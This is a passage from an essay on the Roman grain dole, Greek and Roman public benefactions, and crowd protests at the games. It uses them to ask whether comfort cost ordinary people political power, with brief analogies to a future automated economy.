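A ration of five modii a month came to 60 a year. Devereaux estimates that a household of two adults and several children needed between 100 and 200 modii a year, so one ration covered between 30 and 60 percent of the grain it needed. A family that needed 150 would have had to buy the other 90, as well as oil, vegetables, fuel and clothes, and pay rent.

The ration weighed about 35 kilograms a month, or 420 a year. It would have fed two people if each ate 200 kilograms a year, a common estimate of average consumption. Virlouvet puts the ration slightly below what two people ate. A man living alone would have had grain to spare, but as far as historians can tell, nearly all Romans married.

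The state gave away about 12 million modii of grain a year to 200,000 recipients. Modern estimates of the grain the city needed or imported run from a bare minimum of about 22 million modii to 60 million, so the free share could have been from 20 to 55 percent. Devereaux favours the lower end, with people buying around 80 percent of the city's grain. On this account, the dole was mainly a way to steady prices, because merchants had less reason to hoard grain when everyone knew the emperor held a fifth of the supply. If so, the dole also helped people who were not on the list, including foreigners and slave owners who had to buy grain in the market.

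Devereaux roughly estimates that the dole cost 60 million sesterces a year, while Augustus's army probably cost well over 400 million. The estimate works out at five sesterces a modius, so it would rise or fall with the price of grain. It comes to 300 sesterces a year for each recipient, a third of a legionary's basic pay of 900. The emperors could have afforded a larger dole if they had been willing to spend less on soldiers.

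Augustus assumed that the recipients had jobs. Suetonius, in *The Life of Augustus*, reports that Augustus planned to hand out tickets for four months' grain at a time, so that collecting it would interrupt people's work less often. The recipients asked to return to the monthly issue, and Augustus agreed. Suetonius does not explain why they preferred it, but four months' grain weighed about 140 kilograms, which would have been awkward to carry home and store in a rented room.

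Many of these people were probably day labourers without steady work. A guaranteed part of the family's bread was valuable to them, and Virlouvet cautions against treating the grain as only a mark of citizenship. But a family that lived on the ration alone would have starved, whereas Barnett and colleagues imagine $150,000 a year for every adult. The grain dole is therefore poor evidence of how people behave when they no longer need to work.

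### From the assembly to the emperor

Under the Republic, citizens could elect a tribune who promised cheaper grain and then vote for his law. Within 65 years, such laws cut the price from 6⅓ asses to nothing. Even Cato, who opposed popular politics, helped to enlarge the scheme. But the citizens' control was never secure, because votes could not protect the distributions from a general whose soldiers obeyed him. Sulla abolished them after taking Rome with an army, and Caesar removed more than half the recipients just after winning a civil war.

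Control then passed to the emperor, partly because the people of Rome asked him to take it. In 22 BC disease and famine struck the city. Cassius Dio's *Roman History*, written more than two centuries later, recounts that a crowd shut the senators in their meeting place and threatened to burn it down unless they voted to make Augustus dictator. The crowd also begged Augustus to take charge of the grain supply. He refused the dictatorship but took charge of the grain, and had two former praetors chosen each year to distribute it.

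Augustus boasts in *The Deeds of the Divine Augustus*, his own record of his career, that he freed the whole people from fear and danger within a few days and at his own expense. His intervention was no doubt quicker than waiting for magistrates who changed every year, but citizens now owed to one man's generosity what they had previously voted for themselves.

Suetonius quotes Augustus as saying that he had been strongly inclined to abolish the grain distributions for good, because people who depended on them neglected farming, but that he kept them because he was sure somebody would one day bring them back to win popular favour. By the time he said this, Augustus had little to fear from voters. His reasoning suggests that the possibility of a rival could still protect the dole, as long as popularity helped men seeking power.

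His successor Tiberius treated the food supply as the emperor's own responsibility. In AD 22, when some officials wanted action against extravagant living, he replied in a letter to the Senate, the text of which is given by the historian Tacitus. Tiberius complained that nobody raised the far more serious problem that Italy needed food from abroad and Rome's people lived "daily at the mercy of uncertain waves and storms". Neglecting the ruler's duty to deal with this, he wrote, would mean "utter ruin to the State". The letter describes the people of Rome only as a population to be fed. Tiberius was discussing the whole food supply, not just the free ration, and some of the wording may be Tacitus's own.

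Someone on the list in AD 22 probably received the same five modii as a recipient in 50 BC. But he could no longer vote to increase the ration, add his neighbour to the list, or choose the people who ran the scheme. He could petition, as recipients did over the monthly distribution, or join a crowd in protest. The emperors of the third century added oil and pork at their own discretion.

The dole was steadier under the emperors than under the Republic. Politicians changed its terms at least six times between 123 BC and Caesar's death, and one of those changes abolished it. After Augustus, the ration and the number of recipients seem to have stayed about the same for some two centuries, so a citizen who cared only about grain might reasonably have preferred the emperors.

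One explanation comes from Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which a ruler's promises are believable when the threat of revolt is nearly constant. The emperors ruled from a city of almost a million people, which hunger could make dangerous at any time. Poor citizens in the Italian countryside were much less of a threat, and they got no monthly grain. Custom may also have helped preserve the dole, since an emperor who stopped it would have looked worse than his predecessors.

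### The farmers who paid for it

Rome took much of its grain from the provinces as tax. In the 70s BC, Sicily owed a tenth of its wheat, about 3 million modii a year, and had to sell Rome nearly 4 million more. The tenth alone would have covered the rations of the 40,000 people then on the list. Augustus's 200,000 recipients needed four times that tenth, and by then Rome also controlled Egypt, whose farmers handed over grain as tax.

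Barges carried the Egyptian grain along the Nile and by canal to Alexandria, and ships took a month or two to sail from there to Italy against the wind. The first-century AD historian Josephus claimed that Africa, mainly the area around Carthage in modern Tunisia, fed Rome for eight months of the year and Egypt for the other four. His account leaves out Sicily, but modern historians agree that Africa and Egypt were the two main sources.

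The farmers had no say in this, even when Rome's assemblies still voted on grain. Most were not citizens, and the few who were would have had to travel to Rome to vote. They could complain, which occasionally worked. When a Roman commander in Sardinia tried to requisition clothing for his troops in the 120s BC, the island's communities protested to the Senate, which stopped him. Gaius Gracchus, then a junior officer there, visited the communities and persuaded them to give the clothing "voluntarily". Garnsey and Rathbone think this looks very much like improper pressure.

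Soon afterwards Gracchus, who had won cheap grain for Roman voters, persuaded the Senate to pay Spanish cities for grain that a governor had collected there and sent to Rome. He thus also tried to stop officials from simply taking grain. But the cities got their money because he happened to take up their case, and they had no votes to offer him for doing so again.

In a fully automated economy, machines would do the work that these farmers did for Rome. The farmers at least produced something Rome badly needed, and could in principle have withheld it, but they lived in scattered villages and Rome had the legions. The leverage belonged instead to anyone with enough ships or soldiers to cut off the grain. During the civil wars, Sextus Pompey, a son of Caesar's old rival, disrupted the shipments with his fleet in Sicily. Augustus later forbade senators to enter Egypt without his permission.

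## Public gifts by the rich in Greek and Roman cities

Provincial farmers supplied most of Rome's free grain, but in other cities people owed many of their comforts to rich neighbours. Rich individuals paid for public buildings, food, festivals or games, and the city honoured them for it. Historians call this practice euergetism, after the Greek word for a benefactor. It spread through the Greek world after the death of Alexander the Great in 323 BC and was still flourishing under the Roman emperors five centuries later. Accepting these gifts did not necessarily make people obey the rich, because the givers wanted honours that their fellow citizens could refuse to grant.

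### How the exchange worked

Gifts often began with an emergency. Greek cities had little money to spare, so a war, a food shortage or a building project could force the assembly to ask for contributions. Historians know of about 100 such appeals, mostly from inscriptions. In *Proleptic Honours in Greek Euergetism*, Domingo Gygax (2009) uses them to work out what cities and donors each expected.

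When Cos, an island city, needed money for its defence between 205 and 201 BC, volunteers had to announce their offers in the assembly, and the people voted on each one. The city carved the accepted donors' names on three stone slabs. It also registered those whose offers it had rejected, apparently as a consolation. Domingo Gygax suspects that fear of rejection made some people offer more than they had intended.

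When Colophon was raising money for its walls in about 311–306 BC, it decided to carve the donors' names and the sums they had pledged in stone before anyone had paid the first instalment. Domingo Gygax calls such honours "proleptic", meaning that the city granted them for gifts it had not yet received. The inscription publicly recorded who owed what. The honour was also a gift, and by Greek custom anyone who accepted a gift had to give something in return.

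A skilful city could exchange honours for gifts several times with the same donor. In 160/159 BC Delphi asked Eumenes II, the king of Pergamum, to pay for its grain fund and for decorating a sanctuary. He promised both but paid only for the grain. The Delphians voted him honours anyway and sent envoys to ask for the rest. He paid it and added money for a festival they had founded in his honour, and they honoured him again for this.

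Cities rewarded their benefactors with public praise, crowns, statues, titles and front seats at festivals. A foreigner might also get citizenship or the right to own land. Citizens were open about wanting to encourage more benefactors. Histiaea honoured a man from Rhodes so that "more people may compete to provide benefits to the polis [city-state]".

Cities could also shame donors who broke their promises. Athens displayed the name of a man named Dicaeogenes on a list of men who had promised money and failed to pay. The orator Demosthenes mentions a law that punished broken promises to the assembly with death. Evidence for such measures is scarce, though, and some donors took the honour and never paid.

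Citizens therefore had leverage over the rich, since they could refuse a man a statue or disgrace him. But they could get no more out of him than their good opinion was worth to him. They did not own the land his income came from, and could seldom make him give again the next year. Delphi could bargain with a king because its sanctuary was famous all over the Greek world, but a small town had much less to offer.

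### Compulsory giving in Athens

Democratic Athens preferred to order its rich citizens to fund public services, called liturgies, such as training a chorus for a festival or running a warship for a year. If a man assigned a liturgy thought a richer man had escaped the duty, he could challenge that man to take it over or swap estates. The payer could win some prestige by doing the job lavishly, but the city decided what it needed and who should pay.

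Private generosity made the Athenians nervous. The fifth-century politician Cimon gave freely from an estate that one ancient writer called large enough for a tyrant. *Benefaction and rewards in the ancient Greek city* (2022), a review of Domingo Gygax's book on the origins of euergetism, describes liturgies as a way to use the money of the rich while leaving political institutions in control. The Athenians were also sparing with honours for their own citizens. The general Conon was the first to get a statue in the main square while he was alive, in 393 BC.

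Democratic control of the rich became harder to maintain after Athens lost its empire in 404 BC. The city depended more on its wealthy members, and the prestige of performing a liturgy no longer motivated them enough. From the 340s, the Athenians passed decrees that praised rich citizens' love of honour and invited others to imitate them. Democratic control had thus depended partly on the city's other income, from its silver mines and the empire's subjects.

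The demes, the local districts of Athens, were often small and poor. Unlike the city, which could order rich men to contribute, they had no power to compel anyone and could only offer honours. The historian Robin Osborne thinks they began doing this before the city did.

### Did the gifts take politics away from the people?

The best-known study of euergetism is *Bread and Circuses* (1976), by the French historian Paul Veyne. He borrowed Juvenal's phrase but rejected the theory usually attached to it, that the rich used gifts to bribe the people to leave politics. Veyne believed that after Alexander, Greek cities came under the control of notables, rich men who dominated public life. According to Domingo Gygax and Zuiderhoek's *Benefactors and the Polis, a Long-Term Perspective*, Veyne thought the gifts expressed the social distance between these men and everyone else, and gave the givers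 a particular satisfaction. If so, the notables already had power before they gave, and had no need for such a bribe.

According to Silber's *Entre Marcel Mauss et Paul Veyne* (2004), Veyne accepted that gifts could bring prestige, make a ruling class look legitimate or even buy obedience, but thought that these effects did not fully explain them. He attributed the rest to the giver's pleasure in expressing himself before an audience. He also treated Greek notables, Roman senators and emperors separately, and distinguished spontaneous gifts from those expected of anyone who took public office.

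Critics including Garnsey (1991), in *The Generosity of Veyne*, objected to the claim that the gifts were disinterested, and most historians now see them as one side of a transaction. Benefactors in Athens could apply for honours, as a man named Phaedrus did in the mid-third century BC. Müller (2011), in *Evergétisme et pratiques financières dans les cités de la Grèce hellénistique*, goes further and treats gifts and loans to cities as a form of investment. Still, people can enjoy giving and also want credit for it, so applying for a statue doesn't rule out the pleasure Veyne had in mind.

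Benefactors may also have wanted people to accept their fortunes. Elster (1993), in *A Historian and the Irrational*, recalls reading Veyne on the French Riviera alongside a local newspaper full of gangsters and Rotary Club meetings. Elster came to see a link between the gangsters and the meetings, because some of the money given away so publicly came from dubious sources. In a milder ancient case, the citizens of Tlos, in what is now south-western Turkey, acclaimed a woman named Lalla as "mother of the polis". She had given the city money and managed it on the city's behalf, and the decree in her honour mentions her experience as a moneylender. *Benefactors and the polis* (2022), a review of essays edited by Domingo Gygax and Zuiderhoek, uses her case to suggest that honours protected the wealth of the rich more than their political power. The reviewer also doubts that gift exchange explains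 the whole system, since cities honoured people for good advice and brave service as well as for money.

In a 1985 study of Greek cities and their benefactors, Philippe Gauthier disputed Veyne's dates. He argued that civic institutions kept working for about two centuries after Alexander and gave citizens some control over their benefactors. Euergetism turned into a system of government by notables only from the second century BC, as Rome moved in and the Greek kingdoms declined. On his account, citizens accepted gifts from the rich for those two centuries without losing their say in politics.

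Even under the emperors, assemblies helped set the terms of the gifts they were offered. Rogers (1993), in *The Gift and Society in Roman Asia*, describes how Vibius Salutaris had by December AD 103 offered Ephesus an endowment that included a regular procession of statues. The terms took at least two months to settle, and two groups that Salutaris had left out of the procession negotiated places in it. At Oenoanda, a smaller inland city, a man named Demosthenes promised a festival in AD 124, and the assembly had the final say over his terms.

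Citizens could negotiate over a festival without having much say in who governed them. The assembly approved Salutaris's scheme even though its benefits were very unequal. By then, cities had also stopped describing their own government as *demokratia*. In *Assessing Institutional and Ideological Changes* (2025), Brélaz counts the word's disappearance from public discourse among the most striking changes of the period. The assemblies of Roman times may have owed their remaining vigour less to benefactors than to people with their own money. In *On the Political Sociology of the Imperial Greek City* (2008), Zuiderhoek suggests that prosperous small businessmen with their own political interests helped keep the democratic element alive.

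### Gifts while wealth and office were concentrating

Zuiderhoek's main work on the subject, *The Politics of Munificence in the Roman Empire* (2009), draws on about 500 recorded gifts from Asia Minor, roughly modern Turkey. Such gifts reached an unprecedented level between the late first and early third centuries AD. Zuiderhoek models the income and spending of an average city without benefactors and finds that it could get by, which suggests that a shortage of city money does not explain the gifts. Benefactors' spending was fairly modest and provided the "icing" on the cake of civic life.

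Zuiderhoek therefore offers a political explanation. Under Roman rule, a few families were gaining more of the land and public offices, and city councillors now served for life. This strained the old idea of the city as a community of citizens. Gifts let ordinary people share in the pleasures of city life, and when they honoured the givers, they signalled their consent to the givers' rule. Benefactors also began to hand out cash in this period. *The Emergence of Cash Distributions in the Civic Euergetism* finds almost no examples before the first century AD.

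This is the closest ancient parallel to the fear that comfort could make people accept a loss of power. But the timing could also be explained by rich families getting richer and having more to give away. Kuhn, who reviewed the book, finds parts of the argument highly hypothetical and thinks it generalises from too few concrete examples. Even if Zuiderhoek is right, the gifts made the concentration of power easier to accept but did not cause it. Roman backing would probably have kept local elites in place even with fewer gifts.

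Zuiderhoek adds that townspeople could accept the elite partly because the elite did not exploit them directly. The elite drew most of its income from land that the rural poor worked.

### Many givers or one

Citizens do better when several rich people want the same honour. Suppose three men would spend up to 10,000, 8,000 and 3,000 drachmas to be the city's leading benefactor. If they compete, the first has to give slightly more than 8,000. If the second drops out, slightly more than 3,000 is enough. If the first has no rivals left, he only has to give the least that the citizens will honour him for. A rule that nobody may spend more than 1,000 would also end the bidding, even with all three rivals still in the city.

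Augustus restricted the games that other politicians could give. Under the Republic, ambitious politicians had put on lavish games to win votes. In 65 BC the young Julius Caesar collected so many gladiators that his alarmed opponents passed a limit on how many one man could keep in Rome. In 22 BC, according to Cassius Dio, Augustus put the praetors in charge of all the festivals, gave them money from the treasury, and forbade any of them to spend more of his own money than another. They needed the Senate's approval for gladiator fights, and could hold them at most twice a year with no more than 120 men. Augustus did not apply that limit to himself. He boasts in his *Deeds* that about 10,000 men fought in the eight gladiatorial shows he gave in his own name or his family's, an average of 1,250 per show.

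Augustus also gave the officials in charge of firefighting 600 slaves to put out fires. The measure was sensible, but it was also political. A few years earlier, an official named Egnatius Rufus had become very popular by running his own fire brigade. Rufus later tried to become consul without Augustus's approval and was executed for conspiracy.

Some limits on games were meant to save money. Cassius Dio reports that in AD 7 Augustus stopped paying for the praetors' gladiators because he needed the money for wars and night-watchmen. Earlier, in 18 BC, he had let praetors spend three times their treasury grant on festivals. Dio thinks that this, together with the return of an exiled dancer, made people forget their annoyance at Augustus's stricter rules. Augustus thus got some of the credit for better festivals that the praetors paid for.

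If AI systems produced most wealth, people might likewise depend on several competing companies or states, or on a single one. Competition would give people bargaining power only if the providers wanted something that people could give to a rival instead, as politicians who need votes do. Companies would want customers, but if those customers lived on state payments, competition might improve what they could buy without giving them any say over the size of the payments. States might compete for residents, but after full automation each might prefer that people lived in other states.

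Having several providers could protect people in a simpler way. If one provider cut off a critic, the critic could turn to another, so it would be harder to silence people by threatening their income. This would be true even if no provider cared what people thought, as long as the providers did not agree to cut off the same people.

The ancient comparison is weakest for people who would depend on gifts to live, because Zuiderhoek's benefactors supplied only extras. A baker in Ephesus who offended one of them still had his bakery. These benefactors also lived among the people they gave to and walked past their own statues, whereas the owner of an AI company might live on another continent and care only about the opinion of other owners. Rivalry between givers also may not last. Roman politicians competed for armies as well as for popularity, and Augustus could limit the games other men gave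 because he had already defeated their armies.

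## What Roman crowds could win at the games

Once Augustus had limited the games that other politicians could give, the people of Rome depended on the emperor for their grandest entertainment as well as their grain. But he also appeared before them at the games. After the Senate took over the election of magistrates from the popular assemblies in AD 14, the theatre and the racetrack were the main places where ordinary citizens could together tell their ruler what they wanted, and sometimes they got it.

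### The shows and the emperor's seat

Rome's religious festivals offered several days of plays, mime and dance, and usually ended with a day or more of chariot racing in the Circus Maximus, which held perhaps 150,000 people. Gladiator fights were rarer. As Edmondson explains in *On Public Spectacles and Roman Social Relations*, emperors mostly put them on to mark a victory, a new building or a family occasion.

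Spectators in the theatre sat by rank, with senators at the front, equestrians in the next fourteen rows, and men without a white toga and all women at the back. A politician could therefore hear which part of society disliked him. In 67 BC the tribune Roscius Otho reserved those fourteen rows for the equestrians. When he walked into a theatre four years later, the plebs booed him and the equestrians cheered.

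The emperor usually sat in view of the crowd, which expected him to enjoy himself. Julius Caesar and, two centuries later, the emperor Marcus Aurelius both caused offence by working during the races. Forichon (2021) notes in *Le comportement du Prince lors des spectacles de la Rome impériale* that writers of the imperial period often commented on such behaviour. An emperor who found this tiresome could watch from a friend's balcony, as Augustus and Tiberius sometimes did, but he risked appearing to despise the people's pleasures.

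### How a demand worked

People who want to protest usually have to find one another and agree on a time and place. A Roman festival removed that need by bringing tens of thousands of citizens together on a date everyone knew, at somebody else's expense, and with an innocent reason to be there.

Crowds made their demands by chanting. The best record of an exchange between a crowd and an emperor comes from much later, in sixth-century Constantinople, the capital of the eastern Roman Empire. There the Greens, an organised group of racing fans, argued with the emperor Justinian's herald. Feeney (2026), in *Abusing Your Rulers*, works through the surviving transcript. The Greens began with the usual good wishes for the emperor, then complained that an official named Kalopodios had wronged them. One man directed the chants, as a leader does among football fans today. The herald told the Greens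 to be quiet, called them Jews, Samaritans and Manichaeans, and threatened to cut off their heads. They carried on, accused Justinian of murder, and walked out.

Feeney argues that the walkout mattered because an emperor's authority rested on regular public displays of consent, and chants at the races were among the most visible. If part of the crowd left or fell silent, everyone else could see that the consent was incomplete. Roman crowds had understood the value of silence long before. In 45 BC, Caesar's statue appeared beside the goddess Victory's in the procession before the races, and the crowd refused to applaud even Victory, which delighted Cicero. Applause gave people leverage because the ruler needed it and they could withhold it.

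An emperor could grant the crowd's request and give up what it asked for, or refuse and quarrel in public with people who had come to cheer him. Using force could make things worse. In 498, Anastasius sent guards against hostile chanters in Constantinople and set off a riot in which people threw stones at him. Crowds in early imperial Rome were less organised than the Greens, a chariot-racing faction in Constantinople, so later cases like this one are better evidence of how protests in Rome worked than of how strong they were.

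Josephus writes in *The Antiquities of the Jews* that people in Rome came to the races in great numbers to ask emperors for what they needed, and that emperors usually agreed. He had a motive for describing the custom so favorably, because he was about to describe an emperor who did the opposite. But he wrote in Rome, where many of his readers had been to the races, so he is unlikely to have made up the custom.

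### What crowds asked for and what they got

Forichon (2022), in *Manifestations à caractère politique et troubles à l'ordre public lors des spectacles*, collected 66 documented demonstrations and disorders at shows in Rome from the first century BC to the fourth century AD, and sorted them by date and by what the spectators did. Most began in the theatre until the end of the first century AD, and in the Circus from the second century. Spectators usually challenged the authorities with applause or chants, and used violence much less often. The theatre was the most violent venue, even excluding fights between fans of rival actors. According to Forichon's *Violence et jeux publics dans la Rome impériale*, racing fans mostly just exchanged insults when they clashed.

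Sixty-six cases in about five centuries is roughly one every eight years, in a city that held games on dozens of days each year. Most protests must have gone unrecorded. Ancient writers were presumably more likely to mention a riot than a polite request, so violence was probably even rarer than in Forichon's collection. For the same reason, the recorded cases can't show how often crowds got their way.

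Some requests were small. The elder Pliny says that Tiberius took a well-loved statue of an athlete from a public bath and put it in his bedroom, and that people in the theatre shouted for its return until he gave in. Rutledge, in *Princeps as popularis*, uses the episode to show that the people of the capital could make even an autocrat meet their demands. According to a BCcampus sourcebook, a crowd also made Tiberius free an actor named Actius, and the emperor liked the shows even less afterwards.

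Food was a more serious matter. In AD 32 people protested in the theatre for several days about the price of grain. Tacitus, in a passage translated in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Emperor and the Plebs*, says they spoke more freely than they usually did to an emperor. Tiberius, who was living on Capri by then, scolded the magistrates and the Senate for failing to control the people, and pointed out that he imported far more grain than Augustus had. Tacitus mentions no cut in the price, but Tiberius evidently felt he had to defend his record.

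The most useful concession in these stories came after a street protest. During a grain shortage under Claudius, a crowd in the Forum pelted him with abuse and pieces of bread until he escaped through a back door of the palace. Suetonius reports that Claudius then tried every possible way to bring grain to Rome, even in winter. He promised to cover merchants' losses from storms and offered large bounties to people who built ships.

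Josephus writes that the crowd at the races begged the emperor Gaius, better known as Caligula, to reduce their taxes. Gaius refused, and when the shouting grew louder he sent soldiers to seize the people responsible and kill them at once. Josephus says that very many died and that the others stopped shouting when they saw what the petition led to. He may have exaggerated, since he was hostile to Gaius, who had tried to put a statue of himself in the Temple in Jerusalem. But a tax cut was harder to grant than the return of a statue, because taxes paid for the soldiers.

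Nero also used soldiers to defeat popular demands. In AD 61 a slave killed the official in charge of the city, and the law required the execution of every slave in the household, including the women and children. A crowd armed with stones and torches tried to prevent the executions, but Nero lined the route with troops and they went ahead. The next year he divorced Octavia, and people celebrated a false rumour that he had taken her back. They carried her statues through the Forum and were filling the palace when soldiers drove them out with whips and weapons.

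### The fall of Cleander

In AD 190 a crowd forced the emperor Commodus to kill his most powerful minister, Cleander, a former slave who had risen to command the emperor's bodyguard. According to the historian Herodian, Cleander had bought up most of the grain during a famine, planning to win over the people and the army by giving it away. Cassius Dio puts more of the blame on the official in charge of the grain supply, who made the shortage worse so that people would turn on Cleander. If Dio is right, the crowd was partly carrying out that official's plan.

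Dio says the protest began at the races, when a group of children ran into the Circus and shouted insults that the crowd took up. The people then set off for the suburban villa where Commodus was staying. Edward Gibbon, in an eighteenth-century account reprinted by History Moments (2013), wrote that they left their favourite amusement for "the more delicious pleasure of revenge". Cleander sent troops against them, and they fought back. Commodus panicked, had Cleander beheaded and sent his head out to the crowd on a spear. The fighting stopped, though Herodian says people went on to kill Cleander's two sons and all his known friends.

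### Why emperors did not simply send in the soldiers

In *Plebs and Princeps* (1969), the historian Zvi Yavetz pointed out that the emperors went to enormous lengths to stay popular in the capital, even though they kept troops there who could supposedly crush a riot with ease. Kelly (2007), in *Riot Control and Imperial Ideology in the Roman Empire*, argues that they did so because the governing class doubted whether troops could crush any riot without unacceptable harm, and whether they should.

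The writers Kelly studies thought the authorities should respond to every riot, whatever its cause. Ideally, a respected man would talk the crowd down. A good ruler could use force, preferably in moderation, against people who were already violent, but he was supposed to put up with insults. The orator Libanius tells a story in which a Roman crowd jeered at the emperor Constantine, who asked his two brothers what to do. One recommended a massacre and the other told him to ignore the jeers, which he did.

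Emperors also had practical reasons for restraint. Soldiers usually did well in open squares, but in narrow streets people could throw stones and roof tiles down on them. Several soldiers died trying to stop a theatre riot in AD 15. Herodian writes that in 238 troops in Rome set fire to houses to get at the people fighting from them, and burned an area larger than any other great city. Kelly finds that in these accounts the troops always won in the end. But Rome had no mechanised fire engines, so suppressing a riot could destroy more of the capital than giving in to the crowd would.

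Kelly warns against treating any of this as a reliable record. Nearly all the accounts come from wealthy men who looked down on crowds, and many of them wrote decades or centuries later. Most riots appear in only one source. The writers' opinions of rulers also shaped the stories. In their accounts, emperors they despised never calm a crowd by speaking to it, and they attribute every massacre of people who had only shouted to a ruler with a bad reputation. Gaius may have killed the people who asked for lower taxes, but a more admired emperor could have done the same without later writers mentioning it. Herodian probably added the roof tiles to his account of Cleander's fall, perhaps borrowing them from the riots of 238, which he seems to have witnessed.

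Kelly therefore claims only to show what the governing class believed. Those beliefs could still protect people, because a ruler who expected to lose soldiers and part of his city would hesitate even if he was wrong.

Crowds also had some protection because emperors needed soldiers to fight them. Soldiers could be outnumbered, and they had their own loyalties and grudges. Herodian says that infantry stationed in the city helped the people against Cleander's cavalry because they hated the cavalrymen. He also says that the soldiers stopped fighting after Cleander's death partly because they realised he had acted without the emperor's approval and feared punishment. An emperor who ordered a massacre also had to go on living among armed men. Officers of Gaius's own guard murdered him in AD 41, though mostly for reasons unrelated to the crowd at the races.

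Machines that could clear a street without soldiers, who might die or have doubts, would remove most of this protection. It was never complete, since soldiers did obey Gaius and Nero. It worked best for people ready to fight from the rooftops, and less well for a crowd asking for lower taxes in the Circus, where people sat in rows and soldiers could pick out those shouting.

### Were the games a form of politics?

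Yavetz's puzzle suggests that the crowd's favour mattered to emperors. One reason, according to Rutledge, is that popular support helped them keep the senators in check. Nero took charge of games himself so that no other official could win favour by giving them. On this reading, the games gave the crowd a political channel, but only to the emperor.

Alan Cameron, the leading modern historian of the racing fans, wrote in 1976 that groups like the Greens were really important because they were "not political". Feeney connects this with an older view of the games as a ritual that placated people who had no power and allowed them to complain only as long as the emperor tolerated it. On that view, the games were a substitute for politics. Feeney objects that Cameron defines politics too narrowly, since a crowd can denounce an official or acclaim a new emperor without having an ideology.

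Feeney is right about the word, but Cameron's point is still partly right. The crowd that wanted Cleander dead stopped fighting when it got his head, and there is no record that it asked for a say in who would manage the grain next.

Some Romans saw the shows mainly as a way to keep people content. Fronto, who taught the young Marcus Aurelius, wrote that grain and shows kept a hold on the Roman people, and that the shows pleased the whole population while handouts satisfied only those who received them. Forichon's doctoral thesis, summarised in Ausonius' *Avis soutenance these Forichon*, describes how the Circus shut spectators off from the rest of the city and flooded their senses for hours, so that brief excitement could grow into a lasting passion. On most race days this may well have been all that happened. But hungry or angry people brought their complaints with them, and an emperor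 who wanted only to distract them would have done better not to gather them in one place and appear before them.

The games could also support the existing order while people complained. Even those who booed an emperor sat in rows his laws had assigned to them, and Edmondson argues that spectators learned their place in society from this seating every time they went.

At the games, citizens who had once voted on laws, magistrates and war could only ask the emperor to act. A law on the price of grain would have bound the next magistrate, but Claudius could have withdrawn his help for grain merchants whenever he liked. He did have reason to keep his word, because he would soon face the same people at another festival. But only people in Rome could take part, which excluded the Egyptian farmers whose grain the crowd was shouting about.

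Crowds had even less power to replace an emperor. Commodus ruled for two more years after Cleander's death, until members of his household had him killed. In Constantinople in 532, rioters in the racing stadium proclaimed a rival emperor to Justinian. Justinian's troops killed more than 30,000 people there, according to the contemporary historian Procopius.

In March 193 the imperial guard murdered Commodus's successor and sold the throne to a rich senator, Didius Julianus. The people threw stones at him, and soldiers attacked them. Cassius Dio, who was in Rome at the time, writes that the crowd then seized weapons, occupied the Circus and stayed there through the night and the next day without food, calling on Pescennius Niger, a general in Syria, to save them. Another general, Septimius Severus, reached Rome first. He later added olive oil to the people's ration.

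## Did bread and circuses cost the Roman people their political power?

The crowd that occupied the Circus in AD 193 was calling for a general to rescue it. Two and a half centuries earlier, Roman citizens had elected the men who commanded their armies. The poet Juvenal drew a similar contrast in the early second century AD, in the passage that gave us the phrase "bread and circuses". He puts the loss of the vote before the bread and circuses, though many later readers have taken him to mean that the Romans gave up their votes in return for food and entertainment.

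### What Juvenal wrote

Juvenal's *Satire 10* is about people who get what they prayed for and regret it. One of his examples is Sejanus, who commanded the emperor Tiberius's guard and was for a time the second most powerful man in the empire. In AD 31 a long letter from Tiberius led to his execution. Juvenal imagines the crowd that day melting down Sejanus's statues to make frying pans, insisting that they never liked him, and losing interest in the evidence once they hear about the letter. He adds that the same crowd would have hailed Sejanus as emperor within the hour if he had overthrown Tiberius.

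In G. G. Ramsay's 1918 translation, Juvenal writes that nobody buys the people's votes any more and that they have long since stopped caring about public affairs. They once handed out commands, consulships and legions, but now the public "longs eagerly for just two things----Bread and Games!"

In Juvenal's account, the people lose their votes first, then their interest in government, and only then long for bread and games. He does not say that anyone offered them bread for their votes, or that bread kept them obedient. About thirty lines later he mentions an unnamed man who broke the Romans in and brought them under his whip. Devereaux, in *On Bread and Circuses*, takes this man to be Caesar or Augustus, and concludes that Juvenal thought the people had lost their power through violence. Devereaux also translates the longing as anxious rather than eager, which makes sense for people who could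 no longer vote themselves cheap grain and had to hope that somebody would provide it.

Juvenal was a satirist writing about a century after the events, so he is not a strong witness. Fronto, writing a generation later, was more practical. In a passage reproduced by MIT OpenCourseWare, he says an emperor shows the height of political wisdom by looking after actors and other performers. He thought that neglecting serious business does more harm, but that neglecting amusements makes a ruler more unpopular. This is advice on keeping power, and it doesn't explain how the emperors got it.

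The idea that gifts enslaved the Romans owes more to the French writer Étienne de La Boétie. His essay *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, probably written in 1552–53, describes plays, gladiators and strange beasts as bait that drew ancient peoples into slavery. He thought people who cheered an emperor for a bushel of wheat were fools, because the emperor was only giving back part of what he had taken from them. But La Boétie thought tyranny depended less on gifts than on custom and on the people who profit from it. He believed that people obey first of all from custom, since those born under a master have never known anything else. He described those who profit as a chain, in which half a dozen favourites have 600 men under them, and those 600 have another 6,000.

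### How much power was there to lose?

Historians disagree about how much say ordinary Romans had even under the Republic. Ronald Syme's *The Roman Revolution* (1939) argues that a small group of leading families guided Roman policy and could frustrate the assemblies' formal power. Fergus Millar challenged this view in the 1980s. He saw the orator addressing a crowd in the Forum as central to Roman politics, and argued that the public had real influence because politicians constantly had to win it over in the open.

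Henrik Mouritsen objected in 2001 that only a few thousand people could have taken part in a vote, a figure he worked out from the capacity of the voting areas and the time needed to count the votes. Poor citizens could seldom afford to give up a day's work, so he thinks most political crowds were fairly rich.

Yakobson (2004), in *The People's Voice and the Speakers' Platform*, finds the calculations powerful but doubts that the rich made up most of the crowd. Cicero complained in a letter about the "wretched starveling rabble" that came to public meetings and drained the treasury. Mouritsen accepts that politicians began to bring in poorer voters in the later second century BC. After that, laws that threatened the Senate's authority passed almost as often as laws it approved of. Yakobson doubts that such a large change happened suddenly and points to earlier signs, such as a controversial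 land law of 232 BC.

Even Romans who voted regularly had limited power. Only an officeholder could propose a law, and the magistrate who ran a meeting largely controlled the debate. Robert Morstein-Marx, whose book Yakobson also reviews, thinks these meetings made people loyal to a system that gave them few benefits. Yakobson replies that the benefits included cheap grain, land and, after 167 BC, freedom from direct taxes.

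If Mouritsen is right, most Romans lost little when the emperors took over elections, because they had never voted in them. But he and his critics agree that poorer voters mattered most in the last century of the Republic. The assemblies also voted for cheap and then free grain in that century, so it is the right period to look for signs that the grain weakened the people's political power.

### Did provision cause the loss?

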